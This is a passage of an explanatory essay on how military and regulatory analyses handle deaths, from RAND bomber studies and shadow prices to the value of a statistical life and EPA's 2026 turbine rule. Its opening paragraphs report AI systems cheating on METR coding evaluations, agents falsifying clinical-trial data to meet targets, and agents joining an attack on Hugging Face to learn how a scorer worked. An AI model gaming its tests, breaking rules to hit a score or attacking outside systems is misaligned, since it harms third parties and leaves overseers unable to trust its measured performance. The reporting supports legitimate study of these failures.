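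METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, says in its *June–August 2025 Progress Report* (2025) that systems it evaluated cheated even though their written reasoning showed awareness that this went against users' intentions.

By June 2026, cheating had made one of METR's main measurements nearly impossible to interpret. METR gives a system more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. It then estimates the length of task that the system completes half the time. METR (2026) put this at about 11.3 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol when it counted cheating as failure, and at over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Discarding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with an uncertainty range of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of the three figures robust and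 notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a system cheats. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, tested the effect of such an omission more directly. They gave 12 AI models 40 workplace tasks, each with a numerical target and ethical, legal or safety rules that were in the instructions but did not count towards the target. In one task, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to a clinical trial, found only 30, and falsified medical data to reach the target.

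Claude Opus 4.7 had no violations in 80 runs, but nine of the 12 models had serious violations in at least 25 per cent of runs, and the highest rate was 62.8 per cent. Many models broke the rules even when the instructions mentioned the target without ordering them to meet it. Li and colleagues caution that these rates do not predict how often agents misbehave in ordinary use, because the study used tasks designed to put targets in conflict with rules and relied on other AI models to judge the results.

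The harm can also fall on outsiders. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, most often to learn how their own test's scorer worked. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies.

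The evidence shows that writing a rule down may not be enough when the score does not depend on whether it is followed. It does not prove that the systems behave like the machine in the theorem, which optimises one fixed objective as far as possible.

### When an omission does no harm

All models and intuitive judgements leave something out. Kahn and Mann argue that explicit models are better because an audience can inspect the reasoning and form its own opinion, whereas an intuitive judgement is only as good as the person who makes it. Their memorandum has a section on what their own analysis omits, and none of its eight headings, which include mixed forces and unconventional tactics, mentions deaths.

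Marcus McNabb, an operations research analyst in the US Air Force, is more critical of how the service uses numbers. He complains that planners comparing courses of action often choose and weight the criteria so that their favourite wins. But he too wants to keep the analysis, to show a commander the strengths and weaknesses of each option.

Leaving out a cost is harmless when that cost barely differs between the options. Suppose that a model prefers option x to option y because x is cheaper. Let h be the harm that the model leaves out and v the value in money of avoiding one unit of it. Counting the harm would reverse the choice only if:

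v × (h(x) − h(y)) > cost(y) − cost(x)

When comparing options, only the difference in harm between them matters, however large the total. If two versions of fleet B have different radios, cost $600m and $590m, and each lose 100 crew members, the air force can ignore the deaths and buy the cheaper one. It cannot ignore them when choosing between fleets A and B, which differ by 900 deaths. Leaving out a harm also doesn't change the choice if the option that the model already ranks first causes less of it, as with the guns on merchant ships.

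The analyst does not need an exact value for v. The stripped fleet beats fleet A only if avoiding a death is worth less than $5,000, and most people could reject that without a precise figure. The analyst does need a rough estimate of the harm, both for the options on the original list and for the one that wins the search. Even if the original fleets would lose similar numbers of crew, a stripped version may lose far more.

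Whether leaving out civilian deaths changes the model's recommendation also depends on which decision the model is for. If a turboprop and a jet would do the same damage to the same Soviet cities, they would probably kill similar numbers of civilians, and leaving out those deaths would not affect the choice of bomber. But it could easily affect the choice between bombing cities and bombing airfields.

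## Treating deaths as a limit or as a separate objective

A modeller who caps deaths, or reports them as a second objective, does not first have to put a dollar value on a life. But anyone who knows the options can still work out a figure in dollars per life from the cap or from the option the commander chooses. Economists at RAND disagreed about whether analysts should look for that figure.

### The shadow price of a cap

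Suppose that the air force in the example of the three fleets will accept at most 550 crew deaths. Fleet A would lose 1,000 crew, so the cheapest plan within the cap is half of fleet A and half of fleet B, at $500m. To lower the cap by one death, the air force must replace a little more of fleet A with fleet B. Replacing all of it costs an extra $200m and saves 900 lives, so saving one life costs a nine-hundredth of $200m, or about $222,000. For any cap from 100 to 1,000 deaths, the lowest possible cost in millions of dollars is:

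400 + 200 × (1,000 − cap) / 900

Raising the cap by one death saves about $222,000 anywhere in this range, which is the cap's shadow price. If the cap is below 100, even fleet B exceeds it, and the air force has to replace some of B with fleet C. Switching completely from B to C costs $300m and saves 60 lives, or $5m per life.

| Cap on crew deaths | Cheapest plan | Shadow price per death |
|---|---|---|
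| Above 1,000 | Fleet A | Nothing |
| Between 100 and 1,000 | A mix of A and B | About $222,000 |
| Between 40 and 100 | A mix of B and C | $5m |
| Below 40 | None | None |

An official may not realise that lowering the cap from 110 deaths to 90 raises the cost of saving one more life more than twentyfold. At a cap of exactly 100, the air force buys only fleet B. Allowing one more death would then save $222,000, and allowing one fewer would cost $5m. So someone who chooses fleet B shows only that they value a life at somewhere between those two sums.

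Once a plan is within the cap, the model also gives no weight to preventing further deaths. With a cap of 1,000 deaths, it selects fleet A even if a better-armoured version would cost $1m more and lose only 500 crew. The deaths in the table are averages, so a plan that just meets a cap of 550 may well lose 600 people.

Some people would cap deaths because they think exceeding the cap would be wrong whatever it saved. The shadow price measures what the cap costs, but that gives them no reason to relax it. Everyone else can use the shadow price to compare caps. Suppose two commands face the same choice of fleets, and one has capped deaths at 550 and the other at 70. If the second command accepts ten more deaths, it saves $50m, which the first can use to save 225 lives. Total spending is the same, and 215 fewer people die. This argument assumes only that a life in one command counts as much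 as a life in the other and that the money can move between them, so it doesn't depend on what a life is worth in money.

### The efficient frontier

A commander who does not want to set a cap on deaths in advance can ask for the cheapest plan at every possible cap. On a graph with deaths along the bottom and cost up the side, fleet C is at the top left, fleet B is a little to the right and well below it, and fleet A is lowest and far to the right. Mixes of C and B lie on a steep line between those two points, and mixes of B and A lie on a much flatter one. Together the two lines form the efficient frontier, and their slopes are the two shadow prices.

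No plan lies below the frontier, and any plan above it is wasteful. For instance, combining half of fleet A with half of fleet C costs $650m and loses 520 crew, which is worse than fleet B on both counts. A commander can reject that mix without putting a value on a life.

A plan can be on the frontier and still be unacceptable. The stripped version of fleet A is on it because no other plan is as cheap, but the commander can now see that the $2m saving comes with 400 extra deaths.

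### A fleet that no price selects

The air force could so far buy the fleets in any proportion. Now suppose it must choose a single fleet, perhaps because it can afford only one set of bases and training schools, and a manufacturer offers fleet D, which destroys the same 100 targets for $550m and loses 400 crew. Fleet D is efficient because fleet A costs less but loses more people, while fleets B and C lose fewer but cost more.

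If the modeller puts a price of v million dollars on each death, fleet D beats fleet A only if:

550 + 400v < 400 + 1,000v, so v > 0.25

It beats fleet B only if:

550 + 400v < 600 + 100v, so v < 0.167

No price on a life would make fleet D the best option, because the price would have to be both above $250,000 and below about $167,000. As the price rises, the model switches directly from A to B at about $222,000. Fleet D comes closest at that price, but is still about $17m worse than either.

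This example depends on the air force having to choose a single fleet. If it could mix them, it would buy one-third of fleet A and two-thirds of fleet B, which also loses 400 crew but costs $533m, and nobody would want fleet D. Without mixing, fleet D lies in the wide gap between A and B but above the straight line that joins them, so no fixed price per death can select it.

A cap on deaths can select fleet D, which is the cheapest permitted choice under any cap from 400 to 999. But the shadow price is a poor guide here, because raising the cap from 399 to 400 saves $50m, while raising it from 400 to 900 saves nothing.

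Choosing fleet D is a mistake if every life and every dollar counts the same. The commander pays $150m more than fleet A costs to save 600 people, at $250,000 each, but refuses to pay another $50m for fleet B, which would save 300 more at only $167,000 each. However, heavy losses can do harm beyond the deaths themselves, for example by breaking the morale of the surviving crews, and the last $50m might be badly needed elsewhere. Either reason could justify choosing fleet D. A model that puts a single price on every death leaves out such reasons unless the modeller enters them separately.

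### The disagreement at RAND

After the bomber study, RAND's economists turned to what they called sub-optimisation. As Banzhaf describes it, the analyst fixes some variables and finds the best values for the rest. For example, the analyst fixes the number of deaths, finds the cheapest fleet, and repeats the calculation for other numbers. Each answer is efficient, but the method cannot identify the best number of deaths. It also depends on fixing the right variables, as Hirshleifer had shown in his complaint about the fissile material.

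Ten years after Paxson's study, Hitch and McKean (1960) still used bomber crews as an example in *The Economics of Defense in the Nuclear Age*. They imagined a case in which the cheapest way to maintain a deterrent force, even counting the cost of recruiting and training replacements, would lose more lives than a more expensive one. They cared about this partly because of morale but also because "we are interested in lives for their own sake". They considered several ways of putting a price on life, such as court awards and lost income, and thought none was generally valid. They recommended showing officials the frontier between cost and lives lost and letting them choose.

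In the 1951 paper *What Is the Best System?*, Armen Alchian and five fellow economists had already argued that analysts should, where possible, do more than list the efficient options. Such a list gives the weakest possible ranking. It shows that fleet B is better than half of A with half of C but cannot rank A, B and C against one another. The economists accepted that the Air Force or the Joint Chiefs of Staff would presumably choose a point on the frontier, but argued that any such choice "implies a definite exchange ratio between lives and dollars". If designers could learn that ratio early, they could combine lives and dollars into a single cost and use it to look for the best system.

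The two positions are closer than they look. Hitch and his five co-authors conceded in 1951 that discovering the ratio was "probably impossible in this particular case". Hitch and McKean could agree that a choice implies a ratio and still deny that analysts should supply one beforehand. Alchian soon had wider doubts. In *A Proper Role of Systems Analysis*, Alchian and Kessel (1954) warned that systems analyses could do more harm than good in decisions about aircraft unless the environment in which they were used changed.

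The practical case for an early ratio is that aircraft designers settle hundreds of details that generals never see. One designer might remove armour that saves lives at $5,000 each while another adds an escape capsule that saves them at $5m each, producing a more expensive aircraft in which more people die than necessary. A common figure for the value of a life, even a rough one, would prevent this.

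Officials may not have a figure to give until they have seen the options. According to Banzhaf, some economists of the period proposed working in stages. The analyst would first show officials the frontier, the officials would choose a point on it, and later designs would use the ratio implied by their choice. This seems a reasonable compromise, provided that the officials are asked whether they accept the ratio before anyone relies on it.

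They might well not accept it, since the 1951 paper's claim about "a definite exchange ratio" is too strong. The choice of fleet B implies only a range from $222,000 to $5m, and no single price is consistent with the choice of fleet D. Even a narrow range may be poor evidence of the value that anyone places on a life. The Air Force preferred jets to RAND's turboprops, but it had reasons for wanting them besides saving crews, so dividing the extra cost by the crews saved would not give the Air Force's price for a crew. An implied ratio is better evidence of a valuation if the people choosing saw the alternatives, knew the ratio, and had no other important reason for their choice. Otherwise it is a by-product of the decision, though still useful for checking whether one programme spends far more per life saved than another.

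### Limiting crew losses in a bombing campaign

RAND's models soon allowed analysts to treat crew losses in more than one way. Schamberg (1957), in *Generalized Analysis of Aerial Campaigns Against Strategic Targets*, offered a quick method for finding the bombing campaign that achieved a given amount of destruction with either the lowest cost or the fewest crews lost. In his worked examples, Schamberg minimised cost and treated crew safety as a constraint by requiring a certain chance of surviving each strike.

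That constraint on the survival rate does not cap the number of deaths, and the difference can be large. In Schamberg's model, each strike is big enough to saturate the defences, so the number of bombers shot down depends on how many targets the air force attacks, not on how many bombers it sends. An air force can therefore improve the survival rate by sending more aircraft, even though it loses just as many. Attacking more targets at once increases losses, but less than proportionally. For typical defences spread over an area, Schamberg found that losses grow roughly with the square root of the number of targets.

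In a simplified example with invented numbers, an air force must destroy 144 targets and loses 2√T bombers with their crews in a strike on T targets. Every attack on a target succeeds, and the air force replaces lost bombers between strikes.

| Plan | Strikes | Targets per strike | Bombers bought | Crews lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost, 80% survival per strike | 4 | 36 | 96 | 48 |
| Lowest cost, 90% survival per strike | 9 | 16 | 144 | 72 |
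| Fewest crews lost, 80% survival per strike | 1 | 144 | 120 | 24 |

Raising the required survival rate per strike from 80 to 90 per cent makes the campaign more expensive and kills 50 per cent more crews. The higher rate requires a very large force for each strike, so the cheapest plan attacks fewer targets at a time, and the bombers must face the defences nine times instead of four. Even a crew that flies on every strike is no safer, because its chance of surviving the campaign is about 39 per cent under the stricter rule and 41 per cent under the looser one. A planner who wants fewer deaths should limit the total, or minimise it as in the last row, where 24 extra bombers save 24 crews.

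Schamberg reports that using three times as many strikes as the cheapest plan, or a third as many, raises the cost by at most 20 per cent. He concludes that the cheapest plan is often a good enough approximation when something other than cost determines the number of strikes. That may be true for estimating cost, but in the simplified case, cutting the number of strikes to a third also cuts the crews lost by about two-fifths. If the analyst reports only the cheapest plan, the commander will not learn that a small increase in cost would save those crews.

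Schamberg also warned against ranking weapons by a ratio, such as targets destroyed per aircraft lost, and referred his readers to Hitch's work on sub-optimisation. In the simplified case, a strike on 36 targets destroys three for each crew lost, and a strike on all 144 destroys six, although the bombers and the defences are the same. RAND's 1950 ranking by damage per crew lost would be open to this objection unless the team compared the bombers at the same level of damage.

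### Kent's study of nuclear defence

In 1964 Glenn Kent, an Air Force brigadier general, led a Pentagon study of how the United States could limit the damage from a Soviet nuclear attack. Its main measure was the percentage of the American population that would survive, and its second was surviving industry. The deputy defence secretary asked for the percentage surviving at each level of spending, so that officials could judge how much to spend. Hitch and McKean had recommended much the same approach, and Hitch was by then running the Pentagon's planning and budgeting system.

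The Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Damage Limiting* (1964), the first version of the study, considered an attack on cities by 400 Soviet missiles and assumed a population of 210 million. The first two columns below give its estimates for shelter programmes of increasing size. The third is calculated from them.

| Spending on shelters | Population surviving | Cost of each additional life saved |
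|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | |
| $0.07bn | 38% | $4 |
| $5.8bn | 52% | $195 |
| $16.2bn | 58% | $825 |
| $22.4bn | 60% | About $1,500 |

The study divides each programme's total cost by its total gain, which comes to $0.75bn per percentage point for the largest. The final $6.2bn achieves much less than this average, adding only two points at $3.1bn each, although that figure is rough because the percentages are rounded. All these figures apply only if the attack happens. If its chance were one in a hundred, the expected cost of saving a life would be a hundred times higher.

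Shelters were only one of the available defences. The Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *A Summary Study of Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1964) compared six, including missile defence, fighters to intercept bombers, and attacks on Soviet missiles before launch. Kent (2008), in *Thinking About America's Defense*, explains how his team divided the money. The team plotted the population surviving against spending for each kind of defence and measured the slope of the curve with a ruler. The best division is the one at which an extra dollar saves the same number of people wherever the government spends it, for the same reason that the two commands with different caps gained by moving money. For 70 per cent of the population to survive, Kent's team calculated that the United States would have to spend $28bn:

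- $12.8bn on missile defence
- about $6bn on offensive forces
- $5.2bn on civil defence
- about $3bn on defence against bombers
- about $1bn on anti-submarine warfare

The second measure affected one decision about lives. Kent writes that at high levels of spending, blast shelters in the largest cities saved as many people per dollar as missile defence, or more. His team left them out because they did nothing for industry. That was a reasonable way to break a tie if the two were equal at saving people, but if shelters were better, the team was giving up lives for factories at a rate it did not state. The summary study also gives other reasons, such as doubt that 90 per cent of people would reach the shelters in time, so the team may not have thought the shelters were better.

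The $28bn also assumed that the Soviet Union would spend $37bn on its attack. If it spent more, the United States would also have to spend more to keep 70 per cent of its people alive. Kent reports that the published study put the American cost per Soviet dollar at $0.80 for 70 per cent survival and $1.70 for 90 per cent. His team later revised these figures to about $2 and $6, and he says that Robert McNamara saw the revisions.

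The revision matters because at 0.8 the United States could have matched each Soviet dollar with 80 cents. Kent says the published figures relied on the official rouble exchange rate. That is hard to reconcile with the summary study, which says the Pentagon's comptroller costed Soviet weapons in dollars at American manufacturers' prices. The published 0.8 also looks like a ratio of totals, since $28bn is about 0.8 of $37bn. But an arms race depends on the cost of answering the next Soviet dollar, which could be much higher than the average.

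McNamara concluded that the United States would probably lose such a race and should avoid it. He remarked that critics of a plan to save 70 per cent of the population would point to more than 60 million dead. In Kent's account, he proposed to negotiate a treaty with the Soviet Union to limit nationwide defences, which might then allow limits on offensive weapons. The aim of limiting damage disappeared from the Pentagon's main strategy paper that year. The two countries signed a treaty limiting missile defences in 1972. Kent's recollection, published more than four decades after the briefing, is weak evidence of how much his study contributed to it.

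McNamara asked for a frontier and then declined to choose a point on it. It showed what each level of spending would achieve against a fixed Soviet effort, but he did not expect that effort to stay fixed. If an analyst had given him only the best plan for $28bn, without the cost of keeping up with Soviet spending, it would have been harder to see how much the results depended on what the Soviets spent.

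His decision also shows how implied prices can mislead. Kent writes that the government carried out none of the programmes in the study. In the first version, spending $5.8bn on full fallout protection raised survival in a 400-missile attack from 30 to 52 per cent, saving 46 million people at about $126 each. Taken literally, the refusal to spend it would mean that American officials valued a citizen's life at less than $126. It is far more likely that they thought the attack improbable or expected the Soviet Union to respond with more missiles.

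## Putting a price on deaths

Kent's figure of $126 per life was a by-product of a decision that officials made for other reasons. A modeller can instead set a price on a death at the outset and add it to the cost of each option. For the three invented fleets, with v as the price in millions of dollars, the problem becomes:

minimise 400a + 600b + 900c + v × (1,000a + 100b + 40c) subject to 100a + 100b + 100c ≥ 100

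Each fleet's total is its purchase cost plus v for every crew member it loses.

| Price per death | Fleet A | Fleet B | Fleet C | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.1m | $500m | $610m | $904m | A |
| $1m | $1,400m | $700m | $940m | B |
| $10m | $10,400m | $1,600m | $1,300m | C |

The best choice changes from A to B when the price per death reaches about $222,000, and from B to C when it reaches $5m. These two figures are the shadow prices of the caps. The exact price matters only near them.

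The forecast of deaths matters as much as the price. At $10m per death, fleet C is a better choice than fleet B because it loses 60 fewer people. If B lost 60 people instead of 100, C would save only 20, and B would be the better choice, with a total cost of $1,200m against $1,300m. The duels that Paxson's team modelled made a thirtyfold error in the number of deaths possible. If the team had put a price on crew deaths, such an error would have distorted the choice as much as a thirtyfold error in the price.

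### Replacement costs and past spending

The easiest price to find is the cost of replacing the person. Hirshleifer's $10,000 for training a crewman was a price of this kind, and using it leads to choosing fleet A. Courts and some economists used a broader version, the human capital approach, which values a life by the person's earnings, sometimes after subtracting what the person consumes. Banzhaf writes that most economists in the 1960s seem to have thought this unsuitable because it ignores unpaid work and the person's own wish to live. It also gives the life of a retired person with no earnings zero value, or a negative value if consumption is subtracted.

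Payments to bereaved families have a similar defect. In the late 2010s, the survivors of an American service member received a death gratuity of $100,000 and a life insurance payment of $400,000. These sums replace some of the family's lost income but do not measure the value of preventing the death.

In his 1963 Harvard thesis, Jack Carlson, a former Air Force fighter pilot, looked for decisions in which the Air Force had given up equipment to save men. His supervisor was the economist Thomas Schelling, whom Hitch had hosted at RAND for a year. One of Carlson's two cases was the manual's emergency rules for pilots who lost the artificial "feel" in their flight controls, which covered when to eject and when to try to land. Ejecting saved some pilots but meant losing more aircraft.

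Suppose, with invented numbers, that in 100 such emergencies trying to land would lose 40 aircraft and 12 pilots, while ejecting would lose all 100 aircraft but only two pilots. If an aircraft costs $500,000, ejecting saves ten pilots but loses an extra 60 aircraft, worth $30m. An air force that orders its pilots to eject must then value a pilot at $3m or more.

Carlson calculated from the real rules that the Air Force was willing to give up at least $270,000 to save a pilot, though it might have given up more. He also concluded that the cost of training a pilot easily justified this sum. The rules are therefore very little evidence of how much the Air Force valued the man himself, since an air force that cared only about its investment in him could have written the same ones.

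His other case was the escape capsule for the B-58 bomber, which the Air Force first expected to cost $80m to design. Carlson allowed for typical overruns, maintenance and depreciation, and assumed that the capsule would save one to three lives a year. He estimated that the minimum value the Air Force had placed on a pilot's life was between $1.17m and $9.0m. The top of this range is nearly eight times the bottom, with a factor of three due to the assumed number of lives saved and the rest presumably due to the assumed costs.

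Carlson thought these values were high partly because the commanders making the decisions, such as General Curtis LeMay, had often been pilots themselves and identified with the men at risk. Some of the money may also have bought morale rather than lives, by showing crews that the Air Force valued them. At times Carlson seemed to suspect that the Air Force was overvaluing its pilots and that higher levels of government should review its decisions.

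He also looked briefly at the risks pilots accepted for themselves. By his figures, a pilot in peacetime took on an extra risk of death of 0.00232 to 0.00464 a year for about $2,280 in additional pay. Banzhaf gives these risks in "percentage points", but his arithmetic works only if they are probabilities, equivalent to 2.3 to 4.6 extra deaths a year per 1,000 pilots. Dividing $2,280 by the two probabilities gives $983,000 and $491,000 per death. If the risks were percentage points, both results would be a hundred times larger.

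Carlson himself never did this division. According to Banzhaf, this was because Carlson saw the pilot as weighing a risk and the Air Force as weighing a number of deaths, so only the Air Force's decisions called for a price per life.

### Schelling's step from lives to risks

In his 1968 essay *The Life You Save May Be Your Own*, Schelling asked what it is worth to reduce the chance of death among people whom nobody can yet name, and to whom. His answer to the second question was "the people who may die". He set aside the worth of a human life, which he considered too "awesome" a question for an economist.

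This led to the value of a statistical life, or VSL, which is what people will pay for a small cut in the risk of death, divided by the size of that cut. In an example from the US Environmental Protection Agency, or EPA, each of 100,000 people would pay an average of $100 to lower their risk of dying in the next year by one in 100,000. Then:

VSL = $100 ÷ (1/100,000) = $10m

The group would pay $10m in total, and on average one fewer member would die. Nobody in the group has said they would accept $10m to die, or that they could pay $10m to avoid certain death.

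Schelling suggested that economists could find out what people will pay for a lower risk of death by asking them in surveys or by looking at prices and wages. For example, if one job kills one more worker in every 10,000 each year than an otherwise similar job, and pays $1,000 more, the workers who take it have a VSL of about $10m. Otherwise similar jobs are hard to find, because dangerous jobs also tend to differ in skill, comfort and location.

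The first published comments on the essay were dismissive, but Banzhaf thinks the phrase "statistical life" helped the idea succeed. Officials believed they needed a value for lives, while economists could measure only a value for risks, and the phrase seemed to cover both. The term still causes confusion, and the economist Trudy Ann Cameron has proposed replacing it with a "willingness to swap" money for "microrisks".

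### Official figures

White House guidance of 2003 cited academic estimates of the value of a statistical life (VSL) of between $1m and $10m but did not recommend a figure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations*. By the late 2010s the main agencies were using similar figures near the top of that range. In 2017 prices, the Department of Transportation used $10.0m, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) $10.1m and EPA $9.0m. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* describes a plan to update its figure each year for changes in prices and real incomes, so the amount in current dollars should keep rising. In its standard values for 2026, HHS still bases its VSL on what individuals will pay to reduce their own risk (HHS,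 2026).

In February, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026) withdrew its 2024 VSL guidance and returned to its earlier method. Its reasons included weaknesses in the evidence and the appearance of inflating benefits to support the rules it wanted. An agency can tilt the result by choosing v, just as it can by choosing the measure.

At $9m or $10m per death, the air force in the example should buy fleet C. But a high price does not always make deaths a large part of the total cost. By official counts, the United States had spent about $1,950bn by the late 2010s on the wars it fought after the attacks of September 2001, and 10,371 service members and contractors had died in them. At $8.9m each, the VSL in 2010 prices, those deaths come to $92bn, less than 5 per cent of the spending. The calculation leaves out the deaths of civilians and enemy fighters.

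There may also be an upper limit on v, even for someone who thinks a life is worth any amount of money. Governments take the money they spend from households, and people with less money buy less health care, worse food and less safe cars. Evidence on income and mortality suggests that every $100m taken from American households causes at least one death. If so, a programme that spends more than $100m for each life it saves causes more deaths than it prevents. The exact limit is uncertain because poor health also lowers incomes, which makes the effect of money on health hard to isolate. Fleet C spends $5m for each life it saves, which is well below this limit.

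### Prices from armies and soldiers

Economists have used archival records to estimate what the United States gave up to save its soldiers in the Second World War. They compared armoured units, which relied on tanks, with infantry and airborne units, which relied on men, and also used the Army's mid-war reorganisation of each type. They estimated what it would have cost to lose one fewer man, holding constant the units' effectiveness, how heavily the Army used them and how hard their tasks were. If the government spent money on safety until spending more no longer seemed worthwhile, that cost is the value it placed on a life.

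In 2009 prices, the implied value of a life was between zero and $0.5m for an infantryman and between $2m and $6m for a soldier in an armoured unit. The economists estimated that people in the 1940s valued their own lives at $1m to $2m. If these figures are right, the Army could have saved lives without spending more. Removing $2m of equipment from armoured units would have led to at most one more death, and spending that money on the infantry would have saved at least four lives.

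The Army did not have these estimates, and the supply of tanks, factories and ships must have limited what it could move, so the estimates do not show that anyone thought a tank crewman was worth more than a rifleman. The reorganisations suggest that commanders had not found the best mix. One reorganisation in the armoured and airborne divisions cut costs with little increase in deaths, and another cut deaths with little increase in costs.

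Other economists have applied Schelling's approach to soldiers' own choices. Banzhaf cites work by Michael Greenstone, Stephen Ryan and Michael Yankovich (2012) on how willingness to re-enlist in the US Army depends on the danger and pay of different duties. Suppose one more soldier per 1,000 dies over a term of service in one duty than in another, and soldiers are equally willing to re-enlist for either if the more dangerous one pays $5,000 more. Their VSL is then $5m. In a military model, this evidence has an advantage over civilian wages because soldiers who re-enlist have already seen something of the work and its risks.

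The estimates come from different periods, so the table converts them roughly into 2017 prices. American consumer prices rose about tenfold between 1950 and 2017, and about eightfold between 1963 and 2017. The last column also treats the costs of the invented fleets as 2017 prices.

| Source of the price | Value in 2017 prices | Cheapest fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Training a replacement crewman, 1950 | $0.1m | A |
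| Infantry, Second World War | $0 to $0.6m | A or B |
| Ejection rules, 1963 | At least $2.2m | B or C |
| Armoured units, Second World War | $2.3m to $6.8m | B or C |
| Flight pay, 1963 | $3.9m to $7.9m | B or C |
| Official VSL, late 2010s | $9.0m to $10.1m | C |
| B-58 escape capsule, 1963 | At least $9.4m to $72m | C |

An analyst could justify any of the three fleets from this table. The figures measure different things, so it would be a mistake to average them as if they were rough measurements of a single true price. The first is an expense. The ejection rules and the capsule give minimums for what an institution would pay, and the wartime figures may mostly reflect what it was able to build. Only flight pay and the official VSL are meant to measure what people would accept or pay for their own safety. Their range is much narrower, from $3.9m to $10.1m, but it still includes the $5m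 at which the choice changes from B to C.

### Prices taken from past decisions

A price taken from the Air Force's past decisions cannot show whether those decisions were right. If the Air Force overpaid for the capsule, an analyst who uses that purchase to set v will endorse overpaying again in the next study. The price will also reflect any mistakes the Air Force made about costs. Suppose it approved the capsule expecting to pay $2m per life saved, but overruns raised the cost to $6m. An analyst who divided the final bill by the lives saved would set v at $6m, even though no one had ever valued a life at that amount.

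Past decisions are still useful for comparing one programme with another. Judging an institution's decisions by a price inferred from its own past decisions is circular, but a price from outside the institution avoids this problem. The value of a statistical life (VSL) is such a price, because it is estimated from civilian wages that were not based on military decisions. But wages can also be poor evidence, since a worker who does not know the risk or has no other job to go to reveals little about how they value that risk by accepting the pay.

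### People whom nobody can yet name

Schelling's method depends on not knowing who will die, and John Broome objected to this in *Trying to Value a Life* (1978). Suppose a project exposes 100,000 people to a one-in-100,000 risk of death each, and everyone accepts $100 in return. The project costs $10m in compensation, and one person is likely to die. If an official learned that person's name in advance, no sum of money would persuade that person to agree, so the same method would make the project's cost unlimited. The same person dies in both cases, and Broome argued that not knowing who it will be is no reason to put a lower value on the death.

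Defenders of the VSL can answer that officials have to decide before anyone knows who will die. Each of the 100,000 would rather have $100 and the small risk than neither, and an official who refuses on behalf of one unknown person overrides the wishes of them all. A rule against any project that someone would reject if they knew their fate would also forbid roads and vaccines. I see no way for a government to follow that rule, and people routinely accept small risks in their own lives for much less than safety would cost.

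The value of a statistical life (VSL) is a weaker guide when risks are large. Suppose a bomber fleet has 3,000 crew and 1,000 of them are expected to die, so each faces a one-in-three chance of death. At a VSL of $10m, that risk is worth about $3.3m. Someone who would accept $100 for a one-in-100,000 risk could easily refuse $3.3m for this one. The amount they would pay to escape it, however, may be far below $3.3m, because few people have that much money. VSL estimates describe how people trade money against small risks, and a bomber crew's risk may be thousands of times larger than any they cover.

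### Volunteers, conscripts and commanders

Flight pay shows only how much money people who chose to fly will accept for the risk. Many pilots enjoy flying, and those who most fear the danger have presumably found other work. A conscript might have refused the same offer if he had been given the choice. A model that values conscripts at the volunteers' price is likely to put a lower price on risks to them than they would themselves.

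One reply is to use the same figure for everyone, as US agencies generally do, whatever the age, income, race or sex of the people at risk. In 2003 EPA set a lower VSL for elderly people, who have fewer years left to live, and had to back down after a public outcry. With a common figure, conscripts' lives aren't valued at less because of other people's choices. But a common figure departs from Schelling's principle, since some people would pay more than others for their own safety. The official VSL is therefore partly a decision to treat people equally, and evidence about wages can't show whether that decision is right.

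Schelling wanted the valuation to come from the people at risk, whereas Hirshleifer and Carlson had looked to the Air Force for it. There is a case for using the commander's valuation, since the commander is responsible for the mission and for the other people whose lives depend on it. The value a soldier places on their own life also leaves out the cost of training a replacement and the effect of the death on the unit.

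Yet a commander's price for a life can be too high or too low. Carlson's figures suggest that the Air Force paid at least $1.17m per life for the capsule, while pilots accepted the risks of flying for less than $1m per death. If so, pilots might have preferred part of the money as extra pay, although cash might have done less for morale. The wartime infantry case is more troubling because, if the estimates are right, the Army saved money by exposing men, many of them conscripts, to risks they would have paid more to avoid. This is a good reason to treat the soldiers' own valuation as a minimum and let the commander add to it.

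### When nobody sets a price

Many people find it demeaning to put a price on life. Kip Viscusi, an economist known for his work on the value of a statistical life (VSL), replies that pricing health and longevity brings them into decisions that would otherwise leave them out. Banzhaf recounts that Viscusi began his career criticising official studies of dams, which favoured construction partly because they ignored ecological damage that was hard to price. Marion Fourcade, a sociologist, answers that the public is still entitled to reject monetary values. Viscusi's reply assumes that officials will decide by adding up costs and benefits, which she thinks is open to debate.

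A recent change at EPA gives some evidence of what happens when an agency stops using a price. In January 2026, the agency published *New Source Performance Standards Review for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026), a rule on pollution from new gas turbines. In the accompanying economic analysis, EPA (2026) states that it "is no longer monetizing benefits from PM2.5 and ozone". EPA's own analysis links PM2.5, or fine particulate matter, to premature death. The agency says it will keep quantifying emissions until it is confident enough in its modelling to give the effects a money value. It did not abolish the VSL or announce a lower one.

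The EPA argues that its earlier estimates gave the public a false sense of precision. It cites uncertainty about how many deaths a given concentration of pollution causes, the value of a death, and effects where the air already meets national standards. It also objects to its own shortcut of applying one average benefit to every ton of pollution, since a ton released near a city does more harm than one far from people.

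Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong*, reply that EPA had reported ranges and sensitivity tests for decades and that scientific panels repeatedly supported its methods. They add that compliance costs are uncertain too, but the turbine analysis discusses that uncertainty in only a few lines and still puts the costs in dollars. Hubbell formerly led EPA's work on these methods, so he is defending his own approach, but the point about costs is correct and easy to check. Uncertainty is a reason to report a wide range, whereas leaving the deaths out has the same effect on the total as valuing them at zero.

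EPA's turbine rule tightened the limits for some turbines, at a cost of $19.4m, and relaxed them for some large, efficient ones, saving between $53.2m and $106.4m. EPA reports a net saving of $33.8m to $87.0m. That total leaves out both the health gains from the stricter limits and the harm from the looser ones, so it does not show whether the rule as a whole is good for health.

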